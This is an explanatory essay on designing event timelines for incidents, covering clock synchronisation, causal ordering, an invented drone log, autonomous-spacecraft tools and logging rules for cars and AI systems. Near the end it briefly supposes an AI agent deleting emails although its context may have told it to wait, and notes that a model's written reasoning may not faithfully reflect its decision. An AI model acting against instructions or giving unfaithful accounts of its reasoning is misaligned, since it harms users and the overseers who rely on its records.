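Investigators of the 2003 blackout collected thousands of records from across the grid, but many of the recorders' clocks were not synchronised, so putting the events in order was slow. The task force recommended that power companies use synchronised recorders. An operator who opens a log during an incident also has to work out the order of events, in far less time. An event timeline therefore has to get the order and the causes right and be quick to read.

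### How far apart the clocks are

Computer clocks drift apart even if somebody sets them correctly. A clock that runs fast by 20 parts in a million gains about 1.7 seconds a day. The Network Time Protocol, which many computers use to correct this, compares two clocks by exchanging messages:

offset = ((t₂ − t₁) + (t₃ − t₄)) ÷ 2

The first machine sends a message at t₁ and receives the reply at t₄, both by its own clock. The second machine receives the message at t₂ and replies at t₃, both by its own clock.

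Suppose the example delivery drone sends a message at 10.0 seconds on its own clock. The ground station receives it and replies at 12.1 seconds on its clock, and the reply reaches the drone at 10.2 on the drone's clock. The ground station's clock is ahead by an estimated ((12.1 − 10.0) + (12.1 − 10.2)) ÷ 2 = 2.0 seconds. The formula assumes that both messages took equally long. If one of them took up the whole 0.2-second round trip, the estimate would be wrong by 0.1 seconds, so the offset is 2.0 ± 0.1 seconds.

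A timeline should state that error so that readers can tell which events have a known order. If a drone event and a ground event are half a second apart after correction, their order is certain, but if they are 0.05 seconds apart, either could have come first, and readers may wrongly take their order in a list as established. Time differences measured on a single clock don't have this problem, as long as nobody resets the clock in between. Engineers therefore measure durations with a separate counter that only runs forwards.

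### Ordering events by cause

In 1978 the computer scientist Leslie Lamport published a way to order events without relying on clocks. One event happens before another in any of these cases:

- Both occur in the same process, and the first comes earlier there.
- The first is the sending of a message, and the second is its receipt.
- A chain of such steps leads from the first to the second.

If no chain connects two events in either direction, Lamport calls them concurrent, and neither can have influenced the other through the recorded messages. A cause must happen before its effect, but this order doesn't prove causation, since a drone may receive a command and then stop for a different reason.

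Lamport also turned the relation into numbers. Each process keeps a counter, raises it at every event and attaches it to every message. If a process whose counter is at 41 receives a message marked 57, it moves its counter to 58. A cause therefore always has a lower number than its effect. But unrelated events also get higher and lower numbers, so the numbers alone do not show which events are connected. In 1988, Colin Fidge and Friedemann Mattern independently introduced vector clocks, which can distinguish connected events from unrelated ones because each process keeps a separate counter for every process in the system.

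The method covers only messages that pass through the system. In Lamport's example, a person enters a request on one computer and then telephones a friend, who enters another request on a different computer. The computers have no record of the call, so they may put the second request first. Operators often telephone each other during incidents, so a timeline needs a quick way for them to add calls by hand.

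A timeline can list events in the correct order without showing which inputs a decision used. Software traces can record those inputs if every step carries its own identifier and the identifier of the step that led to it. For example, a drone's decision to descend would link to a landing check, and the landing check would link to a numbered picture, a wind reading and the version of the camera model. Without those links, a reader would probably match the decision to the most recent picture, although the model may have been working on an earlier one.

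Timelines also need to separate when something happened from when anyone knew about it. OpenTelemetry's log record format has one field for the time an event occurred and another for the time the collecting software observed it. For an operator, the time the event appeared on the screen matters more. A reader who knows only when the event occurred may blame the operator for ignoring something that nobody on the ground could have seen.

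### An invented incident as a raw log

Suppose the drone is descending towards a garden. The ten lines below are from the merged logs of the drone and the ground station, sorted by timestamp.

| Line | Printed time | Source | Entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14:32:02.1 | Drone | LZ_CLS clear 0.94 f8812 |
| 2 | 14:32:02.3 | Drone | FSM 4>5 alt 30 |
| 3 | 14:32:07.0 | Drone | LINK 0 |
| 4 | 14:32:09.0 | Drone | OOD 5.2 f8882 |
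| 5 | 14:32:09.1 | Drone | LZ_CLS clear 0.61 f8882 |
| 6 | 14:32:12.5 | Drone | LINK 1 |
| 7 | 14:32:14.9 | Ground | UI_WARN OOD |
| 8 | 14:32:16.2 | Drone | CMD_RX 5571 |
| 9 | 14:32:16.3 | Drone | FSM 5>7 alt 9 |
| 10 | 14:32:17.9 | Ground | CMD_TX 5571 HOLD |

Someone who knows the codes could read this as follows. The drone classified the ground as clear and began to descend. A warning about an unfamiliar surface came at 14:32:09.0. The drone stopped at 14:32:16.3, and the operator pressed Hold 1.6 seconds later, 8.9 seconds after the warning. On that reading, the software averted the danger and the operator was slow to react.

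Lines 8 and 10 rule this out. Line 10 must come before line 8 by Lamport's second rule, because the drone cannot have received command 5571 before the ground station sent it. The ground clock must therefore be at least 1.7 seconds ahead. The exchange of messages described above gave an offset of 2.0 seconds.

### The same incident redesigned

The redesigned version uses the drone's clock throughout and gives each kind of information its own column, or lane.

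| Time | State | Active constraint | Confidence | Environment | Operator and data link |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14:32:02.3 | Hover → descend, from 30 m | Needs 90% to start a descent | Clear, 94% | | |
| 14:32:07.0 | Descending | None | | | NO LINK for 5.5 s |
| 14:32:09.1 | Descending | None | Clear, 61% | Surface unlike the training pictures | Not visible to the operator |
| 14:32:12.9 ± 0.1 | Descending | None | | | Link back; warning appears 3.9 s late |
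| 14:32:15.9 ± 0.1 | Descending | None | | | Operator presses Hold |
| 14:32:16.3 | Descend → operator hold, at 9 m | Stays until Resume | | | Command 5571 carried out |

Correcting the clocks and matching the command numbers restores the order of events and shows that the drone stopped because the operator told it to. Showing when the warning reached the screen corrects the verdict on the operator, who pressed Hold 3.0 seconds after it appeared. Both times come from the ground clock, so the clock offset does not affect that interval.

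The lanes reveal a design fault in the software, which checks confidence before the drone starts to descend but not afterward. In the third row, confidence has dropped to 61%, well below the 90% needed to start a descent, yet the state doesn't change and no constraint is active. This would be hard to notice in the raw log, because the log has no entry for a missing check.

Recording changes of state instead of raw signals keeps the timeline short. If the camera model evaluates ten images a second, it produced about 70 results between the fall in confidence and the stop, but the redesigned timeline has only one entry for the fall. The threshold for recording a change needs the same hysteresis as an alert, or a value hovering around 90% would fill the timeline with threshold crossings.

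Grouping puts the unfamiliar surface and the low confidence in one row because both entries refer to picture 8882. Grouping alerts by arrival time alone could hide an unrelated fault, such as a failing motor, in the same row.

The timeline still shows the gap in the data link after the link returns. The drone can then upload the missing lines, which makes the raw log look as if the operator had received data continuously. Anyone reviewing the operator's decisions needs to know about the gap. As Nolan recommended, the details are one click away, so the operator can open picture 8882, the image the model processed.

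The layout's six columns are hard to fit on the screen of an operator supervising ten drones, and the designer has to decide which changes to include. A live version might show only the last three rows and the lanes that have changed.

### What an autonomous spacecraft did while nobody was watching

Spacecraft operators always read timelines after the event. *Operations for Autonomous Spacecraft* describes tools that Castano, Vaquero and colleagues designed for this at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL). Their example is an imagined mission to Neptune, from which a radio signal takes about four hours to reach Earth. The spacecraft chooses some of its own observations. For instance, it can interrupt its mapping to photograph a plume it spots on the moon Triton.

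Ground staff at JPL work from three kinds of data: measurements over time, messages about single events, and larger files such as memory snapshots. All of these share a low-bandwidth radio link with scientific results, so the spacecraft often cannot send the pictures or the full state that its planner used, which leaves gaps in the record from the start.

The researchers' first remedy is to compare the record with predictions. Before uploading a set of goals, the team simulates thousands of possible outcomes and groups similar ones. Afterwards, operators pick the group closest to what the spacecraft reported and filter the event messages to show only the mismatches. These include unpredicted events and predicted events that never occurred, which an ordinary log would omit. In the drone's timeline, the same comparison could add an entry such as "landing expected by 14:32:23, did not occur".

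Castano and colleagues' second remedy is to estimate what is missing. As an invented example, suppose a plume is present on 30% of passes over Triton, the detector spots 90% of plumes when it works, and there is a 5% chance that somebody set its threshold so high that it detects nothing. If we ignore false alarms, a working detector reports nothing on 73% of passes. After one pass with no detection, the chance of a bad threshold is 0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.73), or about 7%. After ten independent passes with no detection, it is 0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.73¹⁰), or about 55%. Castano and colleagues propose this kind of reasoning with a much larger model that links the spacecraft's measurements, its surroundings and its software. Because an estimated entry is only as reliable as the model that produced it, it should look different from a recorded one on the timeline.

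### Do timelines help people?

Castano and colleagues tried their designs on six people, two of whom belonged to the project team. Over three days, the participants planned an observation and then worked out what the spacecraft had done after an unexpected camera reset. They generally completed their tasks, relying mostly on the timeline and less on a diagram of how the goals were connected. "I did almost all my analysis using the Gantt/timeline chart," said the autonomy engineer, who also used warning messages and resource plots. The tools were mock-ups that a facilitator operated on request, and the study had no comparison group, so it is evidence only that people found the format usable.

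Two laboratory experiments come closer to the operator's situation because they study people who return to a monitoring task after an interruption, much as the drone's operator returns after a minute on another aircraft. In 2005 Mark St. John and colleagues compared ways of catching up on simulated air traffic and found that an explicit list of changes helped people more than an instant replay. Watching a replay takes time, and the viewer still has to spot what matters. In 2014 Farzan Sasangohar, Stacey Scott and Missy Cummings gave supervisors of a simulated drone mission an interactive timeline of past events. Supervisors with the timeline recovered from interruptions faster and more accurately.

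There is little other evidence from studies with people. These experiments support the general idea of listing changes on a timeline, but they did not test parallel lanes, stated clock errors or marked gaps, and none took place during a real incident. Most of the layout advice in this section rests on engineering practice and on the kinds of misreading that accident investigators have documented. Researchers could test it directly at little expense by giving operators either the raw log or the redesigned one, then measuring how long they take to say why the drone stopped and how often they are right.

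### Can software find the decisive step?

An AI software agent can produce hundreds of log entries in one task, so researchers have tested whether language models can read the logs for people. *Who&When*, by Shaokun Zhang and colleagues (2025), collected logs of failed tasks from 127 multi-agent systems. People marked the agent responsible for each failure and the decisive error, which is the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. The best method identified the right agent in 53.5% of cases and the right step in 14.2%. Models were better at identifying the agent when given the whole log at once, but going through the log step by step helped them find the error.

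*TRAIL*, by Darshan Deshpande and colleagues (2025), set a broader task, in which a model has to locate and classify 841 errors that people marked in 148 traces. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, at 11%. The two scores measure different things, but at either level of accuracy, an automatic diagnosis would be wrong most of the time.

Better methods improved the *Who&When* results within months. In September 2025, Alva West and colleagues had a model infer hidden causes of a failure, propose a correction and predict whether the task would then have succeeded. Their method located the decisive step in 47% of the logs from automatically generated systems and 29% of those from hand-built ones, though the second figure is rough because the hand-built set has only 58 logs. *AgenTracer* (2025) trained a small model on failed runs replayed with corrected steps and successful runs with errors inserted. The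 model beat much larger general-purpose ones. Current models are considerably stronger than those of 2025 and may score higher on the same logs.

An automated reader that is right a third or half of the time can still save an engineer work by suggesting where to look first. Nolan advised against strongly suggesting a cause on an operator's screen, so the reader's output should appear there only as a link to the evidence. A model's written reasoning is an imperfect record of how it reached a decision, so a timeline should label that reasoning separately from logged inputs and actions.

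### From flight recorders to an "ethical black box"

Aircraft have carried flight recorders for decades, and Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka argued in 2017 that robots should have an equivalent. Their "ethical black box" would continuously record a robot's sensor readings and relevant internal status. They argued that without such a record, investigators may be unable to find out why a robot caused an accident. In 2022, Winfield and colleagues published a draft open standard for these recorders in social robots.

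Winfield also led the group that wrote IEEE 7001, a standard on the transparency of autonomous systems published in 2022. It defines levels of transparency from 0 to 5 for each of several groups, including users, safety certifiers and accident investigators. A designer can therefore choose a higher level for investigators than for bystanders. The standard is voluntary, and it covers every kind of autonomous system, so it does not specify which fields a particular machine should log.

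### What the rules for cars record

The rules for cars are more specific. UN Regulation 157 covers systems that keep a car in its lane without further commands from the driver. It requires a data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD), which records when the driving system switches on or off, prompts the driver to take over, starts an emergency manoeuvre or detects a collision. Times must be accurate to within a second. If several entries share a timestamp, the record must still show their order, which is a simple form of the causal ordering described above. According to the United Nations treaty record, the regulation has been in force since January 2021 and has 57 parties.

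Such a record can show who was driving but little about why the car did what it did. A new regulation, numbered 185 in draft, covers automated driving systems in general. *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval* (Chen and Hynd, 2025) describes work for the British government on what these systems should store. A triggering event, such as a collision, starts a detailed recording so that regulators can compare what the car did with what it should have done. Conventional event data recorders typically save data only when a crash is severe enough to deploy the airbags, so they may miss a collision with a pedestrian or cyclist.

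GlobalAutoRegs' *DSSAD guidance document*, which summarises the UN guidance, adds that the system must record when a car leaves its operational design domain. The detailed recording includes the car's movements and sensor information.

Experts disagree about how much time around an event a recorder should cover. SAE International's *Automated Driving System Data Logger* (2021) recommends 5 seconds before the event and states that no facts suggest a longer recording would change any crash analysis. The Tempe crash is a partial counterexample. Uber's software first detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, so a 5-second recording would have lost the evidence that the car could have stopped gently from that point. During the drafting of the new UN regulation, one proposal, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, required images from 7 seconds before the trigger to 7 seconds after it. Late amendments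 changed the recording specifications, so the adopted text may differ. Recording after the trigger matters too, because in the Cruise case the car did further harm after the first impact.

A recorder that saves detailed data only when triggered can miss incidents. If a car drives past a stopped school bus without colliding, braking hard or going into fallback, it might save no detailed recording. An external report could also serve as a trigger, but only if it arrives before the car overwrites the data.

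The new regulation is not yet in force. A UN forum adopted it on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). UN News (2026) expected it to take effect in about a month, but under the formal notice from the United Nations (2026), governments have six months from 30 July to object. It will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them object.

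### What the rules for AI systems record

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help identify risks and substantial changes, and support monitoring by the system's maker and user. Companies must generally keep them for at least six months. The article lists specific fields, such as the start and end of each use, only for remote biometric identification. For other systems, the maker decides which events are relevant, so two companies could comply with very different logs. The Act leaves cars and aircraft mostly to their own legislation, but it covers some AI safety components in electricity supply and road traffic management.

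These duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation that took effect six days earlier postponed them. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include critical infrastructure. FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) shows that the date for AI in products covered by EU safety legislation moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

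Standards bodies are trying to fill in the detail. ISO/IEC 24970 will describe common requirements for logging events in AI systems and a shared information model. StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* notes that companies should use the standard with a risk management system. Adam Leon Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, reported in June that ISO/IEC 24970 had reached the final-draft stage and that a related European standard, prEN 18229-1, was out for comment. The European standard would connect the international work to the Act, so that a company following it could presume it complied with the Act.

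OpenTelemetry's conventions for AI agents are the closest of these to everyday practice. They give standard names to steps such as starting an agent, calling a model and running a tool, so one company's software can read traces from another company's agent. Developers still choose what to record.

| Rule or standard | Covers | Binding? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 157 | Automated lane keeping | Yes, in countries that apply it | In force since January 2021 |
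| UN Regulation 185 | Automated driving systems | Yes, once in force, in countries that apply it | Objection period runs to the end of January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 12 | High-risk AI systems | Yes | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| ISO/IEC 24970 | AI systems | No | Final draft in June 2026 |
| IEEE 7001 | Autonomous systems | No | Published in 2022 |
| OpenTelemetry agent conventions | AI agents | No | Still in development in late 2025 |

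Most of these serve investigators, regulators and engineers. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the group that drafted the UN's recording provisions said their primary purpose was to monitor safety and identify when the software was in control. A company could meet the recording requirements in this table and still give its operators a raw log during an incident.

### Storage and privacy

A few thousand entries recording who was driving fit in less than a megabyte, but sensor data take far more space. At the 5 gigabytes a second that Saxena and colleagues give for a car, a 14-second recording would take 70 gigabytes before compression. Recorders therefore keep sensor data in a rolling buffer, which they continuously overwrite and save only after a trigger. To limit storage, the drone could keep every state change for the whole flight, but pictures only from around those changes.

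Privacy rules can remove the information that makes a timeline useful. UN Regulation 160 (reproduced on EUR-Lex), which covers conventional event data recorders, excludes the vehicle's identity and location, the driver's details, and the date and time. This makes it harder to track a driver, but investigators then have to align the recording with other evidence using a shared event such as the impact. For the new UN regulation, GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* describes a compromise in which a display in the vehicle shows when the system switched on and off, with data protection limits on access to the exact times. Authorised readers can retrieve the full data through an interface that follows a public standard.

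With software agents, privacy usually limits what can be recorded more than storage does, because text takes little space but may contain passwords, medical details or private emails. OpenTelemetry's conventions leave out the content of prompts and replies by default. A trace can then show that an agent deleted ten emails, but not whether its context still held the instruction to wait. Developers can store the content separately, with stricter access and an earlier deletion date, and link to it from the timeline. The access rules have to include the operator on duty, who may need the content within seconds, as well as those who investigate later.
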